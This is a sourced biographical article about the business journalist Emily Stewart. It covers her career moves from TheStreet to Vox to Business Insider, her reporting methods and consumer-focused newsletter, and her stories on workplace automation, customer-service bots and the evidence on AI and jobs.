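# Emily Stewart, business journalist at Vox and Business Insider

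## Career from TheStreet to Business Insider

Emily Stewart is an American journalist who writes about business and the economy, mostly from the perspective of consumers and workers. She covered politics for the financial news site TheStreet, worked at Vox from 2017 to January 2024, and then moved to Business Insider. Her Columbia University degree and her work at TheStreet and Vox, which recur across published accounts of her career, distinguish her from other journalists with the same name.

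Most of the information about Stewart's job titles comes from Talking Biz News, a trade site that reports hirings and departures in business journalism. The account of how she moved between jobs comes mainly from an interview she gave while at Vox.

### Columbia, Argentina and TheStreet

Stewart studied comparative literature at Columbia, then moved to Argentina for seven years. In the Storybench interview *Vox's Emily Stewart on the necessity of financial literacy*, she said she had done no journalism for most of that time, apart from a very short spell at a tech blog. The financial technology startup she was working for moved her back to the United States in 2014 and then laid her off.

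The company had been supplying articles to TheStreet, whose readers are mainly investors, and TheStreet asked whether she wanted to freelance. She said yes at about the time Donald Trump began running for president in 2015. Newsrooms were then sending their best-known reporters to follow Jeb Bush, the former governor of Florida, and assigning Trump to people who were "newer and greener", as she put it to Storybench. She thinks plenty of journalists have a similar story.

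Stewart covered the campaign through the markets. The Pulitzer Center's *Emily Stewart*, an undated contributor biography, lists her subjects at TheStreet as Trump's rise and the stock market's reaction to politics and policy. Politics was her main subject there, and she approached it through economics. At Vox, economics gradually became her main subject, and her intended audience widened from investors to almost anyone with a bank account.

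The trade site Talking Biz News gives her title at TheStreet as political reporter. It is unclear when her freelance work turned into that job, because Stewart doesn't mention the change in her account and Talking Biz News gives no dates for it.

The same goes for several other early jobs. Ahmed (2021), in *Vox taps Stewart as senior reporter for The Goods*, lists four of them:

- digital content producer at NY1 News, the New York City cable news channel
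- freelance writer for ValueWalk, a site about investing
- freelance writer for Nearshore Americas, a site about outsourcing to Latin America (Ahmed has it as "Nearshore America")
- head of communications and content strategy at Billionaire

None of the four has a date, and Stewart didn't name any of them, or the fintech startup, in the interview. These jobs therefore can't be reliably placed within the years between Columbia and Vox.

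### Vox, 2017 to 2024

Vox is a general site that specialises in explaining the news. It covers politics and policy, business, science and popular culture. Koala's *Vox*, a company-data page, lists Recode and The Goods among the site's sections. Recode covered technology and the technology business, while The Goods covered consumer culture and money. Stewart eventually wrote for Vox, Recode and The Goods.

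Vox hired Stewart in 2017 as a general assignment reporter. Ahmed says her first job there focused on politics, breaking news and business. Stewart worked weekends, which she says "sucked", and she says she then "kind of forced" her way up.

Her next title was business and politics reporter, which dropped breaking news from the description and put business first. She then became a senior reporter covering business and the economy for Vox, Recode and The Goods. Her title no longer mentioned politics, but she still wrote about where business, politics and the economy meet, according to her Pulitzer Center biography, which names the same three outlets.

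Neither promotion has a published date. WNYC's *Emily Stewart*, the public radio station's record of her appearances, shows that she was already explaining the pandemic's economic effects to New York listeners by 9 April 2020. Whatever her title was that spring, she was working as an economics reporter within about three years of arriving to cover weekends.

On 8 June 2021, Ahmed reported that Stewart had moved to The Goods, the section about consumers. She remained a senior reporter, and Ahmed wrote that she would "continue covering money, business, economics and more". Before the move, she had been writing across three sections, one of them about technology.

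By February 2022 she was a senior correspondent. The evidence is *Vox's The Goods launches 'The Big Squeeze,' a biweekly column about consumption* (2022), which reads as a Vox announcement and which a blog reposted that month. If the blog's date is right, the promotion came in the eight months after the move to The Goods. The column in the announcement became her newsletter on the ways, legal and illegal, in which the economy takes money from ordinary people. (Vox's announcement and Stewart's interviewer both have it coming out every two weeks, while Talking Biz News later called it monthly.)

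Stewart told Storybench that as senior correspondent she wrote more about economic policy. She described her field as business and economics made interesting and "accessible to normal people". She recalled the editors at her Vox job interview asking what she would want to write about, and then told Storybench that money is the most important thing. She seems to have been interested in the subject from the start, though she spent a few years on other assignments before getting a job focused on it.

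### Radio and podcasts

While at Vox, Stewart hosted a short-form podcast called "Tell Me More". Ahmed mentions it in the past tense in June 2021, so it had ended, or she had left it, by then. She did most of her other audio work from these years as a guest.

Stewart appeared on WNYC three times to discuss the economy. The April 2020 segment was for questions that listeners were embarrassed to ask about the coronavirus crisis. The segment on 14 April 2021 covered what inflation is and whether to worry about it. On 2 December 2022, she joined *The Brian Lehrer Show*, a morning call-in programme, to round up a busy week of economic news. The transcript of that segment gives a good idea of how broad her beat had become.

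Lehrer opened WNYC's *Economy News Roundup* by naming three of Stewart's recent articles. In one, she asked whether crypto was finished after the exchange FTX collapsed, and another was about inflation. In the newest, which Lehrer discussed first, she told holiday shoppers not to be rude to staff.

Then they turned to the railways. President Biden and Congress had just blocked a rail strike without giving the workers the paid sick days they wanted. Stewart traced the dispute to how the railways operate, on such tight schedules and with so few workers that one person calling in sick becomes a serious problem. She also explained why Washington had stepped in. One estimate put the cost of a strike at $2 billion a day, and chemicals for purifying drinking water travel by rail. Someone she had interviewed that autumn had told her that replacing a single train takes about 400 trucks. Even the threat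 of a strike would do some damage, because companies slow their shipments beforehand to avoid leaving a train stranded halfway across the country.

A nurse in Iowa called in to say that his employer combines sick days and holidays into one bank of paid time off, and he wondered whether it was misleading to say that rail workers get no sick leave. Stewart replied that she wasn't sure what the rail contract provided and that "I don't want to make things up". Another caller cited a figure from the railways' trade association of 25 to 39 paid days off, depending on seniority. Stewart said the companies would make that argument, and that the unions were complaining about workers facing discipline for unexpected absences. That distinction is real, but she had called the lack of sick pay "really baffling" near the start of the segment, before anyone had given the leave figures. With those figures,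 the issue looked more contested than she had first made it sound.

Stewart's job description had listed politics first, but five years later, when Lehrer asked her why Democrats had not tried a separate bill on paid leave, she said she was not a congressional reporter and that "this is not quite my arena". She guessed that the momentum for social programmes after the pandemic had faded.

The part closest to her usual work was about that morning's employment figures. Employers had added 263,000 jobs in November, and unemployment stood at 3.7%. Stewart said a normal person would think those numbers were great. But the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to slow hiring and wage growth, and strong numbers suggested it would keep raising them. Share prices fell because investors feared the Fed might push the country into a recession.

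Stewart also appeared on *Press Play*, a programme on the Los Angeles-area public radio station KCRW, to discuss FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. KCRW's *Emily Stewart*, which describes her as a business and economics journalist, also lists a segment about the quarterback Aaron Rodgers and conspiracy theories. That subject is far from her usual work, and only the station's listing connects her to the segment. On 16 December 2022, she discussed The Big Squeeze on a fitness podcast (The Far Side of Fitness' *Emily Stewart*, 2022). She also appeared on Vox's policy podcast, *The Weeds*, with Mike Konczal of the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, to discuss why people were unhappy with an economy that many experts thought was in good shape. The explanation offered was that prices had not fallen even though inflation had.

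### Business Insider

Stewart's departure from Vox became public on 12 January 2024, when Roush (2024) reported it in *Vox senior correspondent Stewart departs* without saying where she was going. Ten days later, Roush (2024) reported in *Business Insider hires Stewart to write about business, economy* that Business Insider had hired her. Neither notice gives her last day at Vox or her first at Business Insider.

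Both are slightly inconsistent about her titles. Roush calls her a senior correspondent at Vox, but his summary of her career there ends with senior reporter, her title in 2021. The summary probably came from an older biography. Senior correspondent is better supported, since Vox and Stewart's interviewer both used it well before she left.

Business Insider, owned by the German publisher Axel Springer, is a news site covering business, technology and the economy. The hiring notice gave Stewart's beat as business and the economy, which she had already covered at Vox, a general news site. Her subject had also stayed nearly the same when she moved to The Goods in 2021.

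Stewart had the title of senior correspondent at Business Insider almost immediately. It appears in the episode notes for her interview with the journalist Jane Marie on C-SPAN's *After Words*, an hour-long programme in which a guest interviewer questions the author of a new nonfiction book. They discussed Marie's *Selling the Dream*, about how multilevel marketing companies, whose sellers earn money partly by recruiting other sellers, make their profits. The subject would have suited Stewart's old newsletter. A television listing, *Jane Marie* (2024), dates the broadcast to 7 March 2024, about six weeks after the hiring notice.

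Her other known broadcast role at Business Insider is on "Well Spent", a video podcast about why people buy what they buy and how they pay for it. Her colleague Katie Notopoulos hosts the 45-minute episodes. Roush (2025), in *Business Insider launches "Well Spent" video podcast*, named Stewart as a contributor, alongside the real estate correspondent James Rodriguez and the producer A. C. Fowler.

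That notice, from 3 November 2025, is also the last dated confirmation of Stewart's title, senior correspondent. It does not mention her beat, and the clearest source for that is still the January 2024 hiring notice. *Business Insider's Risky Business* (Darcy, 2026) describes deep layoffs at the company in 2025. Since both notices, Business Insider has cut a little under 5% of its newsroom in 2026, and its chief executive, Barbara Peng, has announced that she would leave by the end of June, according to MediaPost's *Barbara Peng Is Leaving Her Post As CEO Of 'Business Insider'* (2026). Stewart's title as of late 2026 is therefore best given with the November 2025 date.

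## How Stewart finds and reports a story

The main source on how Stewart works is her interview with Storybench, probably from late 2022. She said she finds ideas in conversation, phones people instead of reading papers, looks for more than one kind of source, and tries to write stories in which readers recognise themselves. Her Vox articles mostly fit that description, though least closely in the range of people she interviews.

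### Finding ideas and calling people

Stewart told Storybench that during a conversation or interview, somebody sometimes says something that she realises is "the actual thing". At the time, she was working on a story about New York's legal cannabis market, which had come up in conversation and was proving harder than she expected. Some ideas never work out, and she said she sometimes ends up hating stories she pitched herself.

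Other ideas come from the internet. Stewart credited some of her successful stories to watching people like Joe Weisenthal, co-host of the finance podcast *Odd Lots*, for subjects starting to circulate among finance and economics obsessives. She also recommended the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, so she evidently reads plenty of economic news. She avoids academic papers, saying, "I just want to call the author."

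In June 2021, for example, Stewart wrote about credit card rewards for Vox. Banks charge shops a fee each time a customer pays by card, and those fees help fund the customer's points or cash back. Shops recover the fees through their prices, which people without rewards cards pay too. Stewart relied on Aaron Klein, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, a think tank. She interviewed him and used an example from an article he had written for NBC News. In that example, a family that spends $80,000 a year on a card with 1.5% cash back gets $1,200. The government doesn't usually tax that money as income, so Klein estimated that it was worth about $2,000 in pre-tax earnings (which implies a tax rate of 40%).

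That explanation is much clearer than most papers would offer, but it ties the article closely to one researcher's view. A critical essay from AIER, a free-market think tank, even calls the argument the "Klein-Stewart thesis".

Stewart told Storybench that everybody in economic journalism talks to the same people, who tend to be white men. She tries not to publish a story with only one type of interview, because people "have quite different perspectives".

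### The lumber shortage

One of Stewart's favourite stories was about the 2021 lumber shortage, which she admitted sounds "incredibly boring". Lumber prices had become an internet meme by then. She enjoyed asking people who don't often talk to the media very basic questions, such as why wood had become so expensive.

The National Interest's *No Wood* summarises a Vox article from around May 2021 that is almost certainly this one, although the summary doesn't name the reporter. For years, 1,000 board feet of lumber had cost between $200 and $400, but the price was now over $1,000. In the article's example, wood that would once have cost a housebuilder $10,000 now cost $40,000.

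The explanation starts with many people in the industry expecting a lean period when the pandemic began. Instead, housebuilding recovered unusually fast, and people stuck at home started renovating. Some producers couldn't increase output quickly, partly because of Covid restrictions. The South had plenty of wood but not enough sawmills.

This last detail is probably the most useful in the story, because a reader who hears "lumber shortage" is likely to picture a shortage of trees. If the bottleneck is the mills, high prices mostly benefit mill owners. One of them, Steve Swanson, told Vox that his business was doing "very, very well" after a decade in which it had "suffered dramatically". That decade may also help explain the lack of mill capacity, since few people build sawmills when the industry is losing money.

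The other person in The National Interest's summary is Stinson Dean, the chief executive of Deacon Lumber. He told Vox that the speed of the recovery had surprised him and the whole industry. Other outlets also interviewed Dean that year. Fortune (2021) had quoted him in April, and Odd Lots' *Transcript* records a return appearance to explain why lumber prices had crashed. Stewart follows that podcast for ideas.

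Stewart's use of Swanson is some evidence that she searched more widely for sources, since a mill owner knows things that a lumber executive might not. But both men sell wood, and neither could describe having a house half built when the price quadrupled. The National Interest quotes only these two, and Stewart's full article may also have included buyers.

### Pandemic purchases

Stewart's summer 2022 Vox article, "The pandemic impulse purchases we grew to hate", starts from something familiar to many readers, such as owning an exercise bike, rather than a subject few of them know anything about, such as sawmills. She told Storybench that her stories on this subject were her most popular recent ones, because everybody has bought something and later wondered why.

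The article opens with Marta Crilly, an archivist in Boston who bought a patio heater in 2020 and had since spent nearly a year failing to give it away. Michael Avery in Los Angeles bought a bicycle, then paid for a hitch so that his car could carry it. He used the hitch once. A retired woman whom Stewart calls Doreen resents her dog, which can't cope with long drives and has ruined her travel plans. (Doreen is a pseudonym, because "people can get pretty wound up about dogs".)

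Stewart also interviewed two academics. Ross Steinman, a psychologist at Widener University, said people feel regret when they believe a different choice would have turned out better. Aparna Labroo, who teaches marketing at Northwestern University, said some buyers had overestimated how long their new circumstances would last. A purchase that made sense in 2020 could be useless by 2022. Avery and other buyers misjudged the future much as the lumber producers did when they expected a slump that didn't come.

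The mix of shoppers and academics meets Stewart's rule about using more than one type of interview, but it adds little range in income. The shoppers include an archivist, a retired couple, a former teacher and a hospital human resources worker, and their mistakes include a Peloton exercise bike and a PlayStation 5. Interviewing people who regret buying a Peloton in 2020 leaves out those who couldn't afford one.

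The article is also weaker on how common regret was. Stewart cites polls in which more than two-thirds of new homebuyers had regrets, but for smaller purchases she points to Google searches and secondhand listings. After a company sells a record number of bikes, more used ones will be listed for sale even if most owners are happy. Stewart says she was one of the happy owners.

Some public radio listeners recognised themselves in the article. The host Brian Lehrer built a phone-in around it on WNYC, crediting Stewart. One caller had bought a "clown wardrobe" for a glamorous life that never started. A nurse had spent almost $1,400 on a protective suit with an air filter and used it once. But another caller loved her hot tub, and Lehrer said at the end that more callers were happy with their purchases than regretted them. The callers weren't a representative sample, but their answers are a useful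 reminder that Stewart had looked for people with regrets.

Stewart told Storybench that she was trying to write shorter and worried about people who leave after two paragraphs. This article is under 2,000 words, and its first two paragraphs are entirely about the patio heater. Her broader argument, that Americans try to solve too many problems by spending money, comes near the end, so readers who leave early miss it.

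### The Big Squeeze

Stewart got the idea for her newsletter, The Big Squeeze, from an experience at home. She told Storybench that she lived in the middle of Brooklyn and had only one internet provider to choose from, which could charge whatever it liked. The newsletter was nearly called "That's how they get you", which she thought might have been a better title.

Stewart thought there were already plenty of stories about scams, but that people accept many legal arrangements as normal without asking whether they should. For example, a customer with only one choice of internet provider can be stuck without anyone breaking the law.

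Her situation wasn't rare. The New York City Public Advocate (2026), an elected city watchdog, reports that many residents still have only one provider in their neighbourhood, and that the lack of competition raises prices. *Why New York City Should Not Build a Municipal Broadband Network* makes the opposite case, using federal data from June 2025. In that data, 68.6% of Brooklyn homes could get reasonably fast wired internet from at least two companies and 97.2% from at least one, which leaves about 29% with exactly one. If home internet over a wireless signal counts as competition, 92.8% had a choice. Stewart was describing a problem that affected a large minority of Brooklyn a few years earlier, though the size of that minority depends on whether wireless is a good enough substitute.

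The first column, in February 2022, was about sports betting. According to *Vox's The Goods launches 'The Big Squeeze,' a biweekly column about consumption*, Stewart was an amateur gambler who didn't watch much sport, and she got excited about a parlay, a single bet on several outcomes that pays only if all of them happen. Each added outcome makes the potential payout larger and a win less likely, so somebody with little interest in the games might still enjoy one.

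Stewart then turned to the business of sports betting. Some states had legalised it, companies such as FanDuel and DraftKings were buying up advertising space, and large media companies were investing. She looked at who benefits, including the states and the betting companies, and at how customers lose money, hand over personal data and sometimes become addicted. The subject suits the newsletter because the betting is legal, heavily advertised and fun. It was also awkward for her employer. Vox disclosed in its announcement that SB Nation, a sports site with the same parent company, had a partnership with DraftKings.

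The newsletter may have slowed from its planned two issues a month by the time Stewart left Vox, which would explain why Roush calls it monthly.

Stewart has continued with the theme at Business Insider. In August 2026 she interviewed Carolyn Carter, a senior attorney at the National Consumer Law Center, about New York mayor Zohran Mamdani's efforts against fees, scams and bureaucratic hassles (NCLC 2026). The interview partly concerned the "annoyance economy", the small administrative obstacles that take up people's time and money. Carter said that junk fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions add up to a long-term drain on customers.

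### Calling capitalism a scam while asking for humility

Stewart told Storybench that the newsletter's theme was "the scam that is capitalism", which she thought was correct even if it sounded a bit lame. She also said economic reporters needed some humility. Inflation was high, employers were still hiring, and it wasn't clear whether the country was in a recession. She thought the most accurate answer was that nobody was quite sure what was going on.

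These views are compatible up to a point. Stewart can reasonably be unsure about a recession, which is hard to predict, and still be sure how many internet providers serve a flat, which anybody can find out.

Lumber prices were hard to predict in 2021. In April, Dean told Fortune that futures contracts, in which traders agree a price for later delivery, pointed to high prices for quite some time. *The supply chain is so dysfunctional even lumber prices are back up* (Lambert, 2021) gives the price as $1,515 in May and $389 in August, back within its old normal range. By December it had risen 120%. People treated these swings as evidence about the whole economy. Michigan Public (2021) reported in July that the surge had become a symbol of runaway inflation, and the fall then seemed to support the Federal Reserve's view that price spikes would be temporary. The Vox article holds up better than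 either theory because, at least in The National Interest's summary, it explains how prices had risen and doesn't predict where they would go.

Stewart was similarly careful about inflation later. A colleague at Vox (2023) cites her reporting for the same explanation that came up on *The Weeds*, that prices had stayed high, which mostly describes what had already happened.

The credit card article is less cautious. Stewart wrote that the American economy is "stacked in favor of the wealthy and corporations", and the headline used the phrase "the ugly truth", though an editor may have written it. The fees and the tax advantage are real, but it's harder to say who subsidises whom. Some cardholders pay far more in interest than they earn in points, and people with good incomes can make that mistake too. A simple story about the poor subsidising the rich leaves some of this out. Stewart could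 have shown more of the humility she recommended for inflation.

### Office workers and shift workers

Stewart told Storybench that Vox's audience was "pretty white, affluent", and that advertisers want to reach affluent people. She said she could write endless stories about bosses making people return to the office and they would get "a million clicks". Many more workers didn't know their hours from one week to the next, she said, and she wished she could find a way to make readers care about that.

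Stewart was right that unstable work schedules are a large problem. Equitable Growth's *New research shows unstable schedules do not offer more flexibility* puts the share of American civilian employees who have them at 10% to 30%. Even the lower figure means well over ten million people. *The Economic Incidence of Schedule Unpredictability in Hourly Work* (Farkas, 2025), which used records covering nearly a million employees at thousands of small restaurants and shops, also found that unpredictable hours were widespread. Stewart's claim that this affects "many more people" than office disputes is harder to confirm, because the range is wide and many Americans work in offices.

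It's unclear whether Stewart ever wrote the scheduling story. But she did write indirectly about people with less money than her readers, by putting the reader in the story as a customer. The credit card article is about "your" rewards card and who else pays for it. Her December 2022 article asking holiday shoppers to be polite also treats the reader as a customer, while the problem it describes is one that staff face.

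Stewart has said that readers like to feel that "the man" is cheating them and don't like to feel complicit. The pandemic purchases article is more comfortable to read, because readers can laugh at their own air fryers and the mistake harmed nobody else. Its popularity fits her description of the audience and suggests that it would have been hard to interest them in the scheduling story. She did explain a scheduling problem on the radio, in the railway workers' dispute, but by then a strike was threatening everyone else's deliveries.

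## AI in Stewart's reporting on companies, consumers and workers

Stewart has written about AI mainly as a small part of larger stories about how companies cut costs. Two of her articles deal directly with automation. A Vox article from July 2021 is about how technology changes people's jobs, and a Business Insider article, which she discussed on the radio in September 2024, is about customer service bots. AI safety, catastrophic risk and AI regulation don't come up in the Vox article or the radio interview, and there is no sign that she has written about them elsewhere.

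### Technology that makes jobs worse

Stewart's Vox article *Robots Were Supposed to Take Our Jobs. Instead, They're Making Them Worse*, reposted by Portside, begins with two familiar predictions, that machines will free people from repetitive work and that they will put millions of people out of a job. Andrew Yang had built much of his presidential campaign on the second, arguing that the country would need a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. Stewart notes that executives like this prediction too. When somebody suggests paying $15 an hour, they reply that machines will take the orders at McDonald's instead, which she calls "an effective scare tactic for some workers".

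Stewart argued that talk of technology replacing workers distracts from what it was already doing to people who still had jobs. Brian Chen, a lawyer at the National Employment Law Project, told her that employers have always wanted to get the most out of workers for the least money. If technology makes it cheaper to watch and control people, employers will use it.

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu explained how tracking workers can affect their pay. Decades ago, a company that wanted a delivery driver to work a bit faster might have offered more money. A company that tracks the driver all day can penalise a few wasted seconds instead of paying extra. This is probably the most useful idea in the article, because it explains how technology can lower workers' pay without replacing them or making them less productive. But Acemoglu's driver is hypothetical, and Stewart gives no figures for how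 much pay workers have lost this way.

AI first appears in the passage on Amazon, whose delivery drivers reportedly had to consent to being watched by it. Stewart also cites Josh Dzieza of the technology site the Verge, who described a call centre worker who said "sorry" a lot to satisfy an AI system that monitored empathy. Most of the article is about other technology, such as warehouse robots, tracking software and the apps that gig workers use. Stewart doesn't carefully distinguish AI from the rest, but this doesn't weaken her argument, because a motion sensor can cost a driver a bonus as easily as an AI camera.

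The evidence on warehouses is weaker. Stewart cites a report that injuries were more common in Amazon warehouses with robots than in those without. That fits her view that automation puts more pressure on the remaining workers, but Amazon may have put robots in its busiest warehouses, where more people would get hurt anyway. She also quotes nobody from Amazon, including warehouse workers and spokespeople, although the company is her main example.

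### Drivers and their apps

Stewart quotes more people in her reporting on gig work. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said in 2016 that developing a driverless car was "basically existential" for the company. Uber put $1 billion into the effort and sold the unit in December 2020, and Lyft sold its own a few months later. Stewart concluded that driverless cars weren't central to Uber's business, at least in the near future. Chris Frank, an analyst at S&P Global, told her that drivers would still be a big part of it in five or ten years. The sale is fairly weak evidence for this, since Uber can still use driverless cars that somebody else builds.

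Meanwhile, the apps were managing the drivers. Carlos Ramos, a former Lyft driver in San Diego who had become a labour organiser, suspected that Lyft's app stopped offering rides to drivers who had cancelled or refused too many. He couldn't check, because the company keeps its system secret.

Lyft denied ever doing this. It also told Vox that people drive for the freedom to choose their hours and can turn down any ride, which they couldn't do in most traditional jobs. Stewart agreed that drivers have much more autonomy than Amazon warehouse workers, but pointed out that the companies still steer them with incentives. Lyft's argument still mostly holds, because drivers can ignore an incentive they dislike and stop driving.

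But the freedom is worth less to somebody who needs the money. Chase Copridge, who had worked for five apps in California, told Stewart that he turned down deliveries paying as little as $2, knowing that somebody more desperate might take them.

There was a similar disagreement about pay. Gig companies had spent $200 million on Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that let them treat drivers as contractors. They said drivers would earn at least 120% of the state's minimum wage, but this figure counted only the time spent driving. Before the vote, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley had estimated that the measure guaranteed $5.64 an hour. The companies' coalition replied that most drivers work less than ten hours a week. Those short hours may explain why many drivers don't depend on the job for health insurance, but they don't raise the hourly pay.

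Stewart concluded that none of this is inevitable and that the real problem is "what your boss wants the robot to do". Employers can use technology this way because unions have declined and American labour law assumes full-time jobs. She wrote that the laws could change, and that "many would argue" they should.

Stewart did acknowledge that automation was taking some jobs, especially in manufacturing. An account published by the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a left-wing German foundation, suggests that it is taking warehouse jobs too. In it, a worker named Hylton describes an Amazon warehouse near Birmingham, England, on the site of a closed Jaguar factory. Amazon introduced robots there in 2020, and Hylton says that people now work on only three of the sixteen lines. Although he describes only one warehouse, and Amazon may have moved people to other tasks, his account is much closer to the old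 fear that robots will take jobs than to Stewart's headline.

### Paying to speak to a person

In 2024, Stewart wrote an article for Business Insider about why it is so hard to get a human being on the phone. *Calling customer service?* (Ryssdal and Terenzio, 2024) gives an edited transcript of her interview about it on *Marketplace*, a public radio business programme. She said companies would rather not pay people to talk to customers, so they had closed call centres and left callers with bots and automated systems that "seem designed to prevent" them from reaching anybody.

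In the interview, Stewart was talking about the cost of staff, and AI is at most one way to avoid that cost. She never mentioned AI, and the bots she had in mind could be anything from a recorded phone menu to a chatbot built on a language model.

In the interview, Stewart also discussed companies that sell human contact as an extra. She said that Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile charge customers $5 or $10 to pay a bill by phone with an agent's help. Yahoo charges for phone support. Some investment firms offer a specialised phone adviser only to customers who invest $50,000, and airlines send passengers with elite status to better service as soon as they call. These examples don't fit very well with what Stewart called "the death of the customer service hotline", because in most of them the hotline still exists, but only for people who pay.

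Kai Ryssdal, the host, suggested that younger customers might not expect to reach a person. Stewart agreed that many millennials and members of Gen Z say they are happy with a chatbot. But she cited research by the consulting firm McKinsey that found that for premium products, Gen Z customers phone about as often as baby boomers and more often than millennials. McKinsey's theory is that Gen Z customers see a phone call as a kind of concierge service. This answers Ryssdal's point for people with a $600 credit card, but plenty of customers may prefer the bot for a routine question about a delivery.

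The phone companies argued in their defence that customers have plenty of other ways to pay a bill. Stewart replied that an older person may want to talk to somebody. She said she would pay too if enough money were involved, and would probably spend $10 to sort out a problem with a $500 rug.

Companies have kept moving in the direction she described. In 2024, the payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, according to Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026). Septianto (2026) reports in *Human-like AI not always the answer in customer service* that Commonwealth Bank's AI platform now handles more than 2 million customer conversations a month. Both figures come from the companies, and neither measures how many customers had their problems solved.

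Stewart described phone service as the luxury. Some of the bank's conversations are spoken, which changes her story a little, because a company whose AI can talk could offer phone service to everybody and still charge extra for a human.

The call centre worker in the 2021 article apologised to please an AI monitor, but in the 2024 interview Stewart said that companies had shut their call centres because "they don't want to pay people". Technology seems to have made customer service jobs worse and then eliminated some of them. Stewart gave no employment figures, so it's unclear how many.

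### Evidence on job losses since 2021

Stewart was writing about drivers and warehouse workers in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Most later evidence on AI and employment concerns office workers, so it can't directly test what she said about warehouses, but it is relevant to whether she was right to treat mass replacement of workers as a distraction.

Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, has published some of the strongest evidence supporting her view. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, describes a July 2026 essay in which McCrory wrote that he saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market so far. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it had not risen faster among people whose jobs include many tasks that Anthropic's model, Claude, is used to automate. McCrory didn't expect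 AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

His own chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. By June 2026, Amodei was calling for measures including a universal basic income, much as Yang had.

McCrory's explanation, that no occupation on the Labor Department's list consists entirely of tasks Claude can handle, resembles a point Stewart made in 2021. She wrote that a machine may leave a job in place but turn it from middle-skill work into low-skill work with lower pay. McCrory is more optimistic about the work that remains, because he finds that people with more expertise get better results from Claude. Unemployment figures can't show which of them is right, since someone whose job has got worse still counts as employed.

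Economists at SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, also find that employment is fairly stable in the occupations most exposed to AI. Job postings for software developers have grown faster than those for other occupations over the past year.

McCrory's figures could still miss losses in the entry-level jobs that Amodei was worried about. Unemployment figures by occupation generally sort people by their last job, so a graduate who never got an office job doesn't show up as an unemployed office worker. If AI is discouraging companies from hiring beginners, Stewart was too quick to dismiss the fear of replacement, at least for people starting office careers.

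### What executives gain by blaming AI

Stewart's remark about scare tactics has held up better. It implies that threatening to automate can help an employer even if the automation never happens. In her example, the threat discouraged workers from asking for higher pay. Brady (2026), in *One reason CEOs tie layoffs to AI?*, describes a newer use, which is to motivate the remaining employees to adopt the technology. Executives must also consider investors, who want proof that spending on AI is paying off. Axios reports that chief executives have become more careful about linking AI to job cuts as economic worries have grown. What they say about AI and layoffs may therefore depend more on their audience than on what AI can do.

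AI washing means overstating AI's part in a product or a business decision. Fortune (2026) reports that the research firm Forrester has used the term for layoffs that companies blame on AI but make for other reasons, or make too early because they expect AI to save money. Fortune also found that some of the year's biggest layoffs, including 14,000 at Amazon, didn't appear to result directly from AI. Stewart used neither "AI washing" nor "AI hype" in the Vox article or the *Marketplace* interview, though she began the article by saying that the robot revolution is "always allegedly just around the corner".

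Stewart's employer, Business Insider, announced layoffs and a bigger role for AI in the same memo, which chief executive Barbara Peng sent on 29 May 2025. *Business Insider to cut 21% of staff* (Roush, 2025) reproduces the memo. Peng wrote that the company was going "all-in on AI". More than 70% of employees already used the business version of ChatGPT regularly, and the goal was 100%. The company had also launched an AI search tool and an AI-powered paywall.

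Peng attributed the cuts to the risk of losing web traffic rather than to AI replacing staff. About 70% of the business depended on that traffic to some degree, and she wanted a company small enough to survive "extreme traffic drops". The company was also leaving most of its commerce business, which relied on search. Peng didn't mention Stewart, who was still a senior correspondent there that November.
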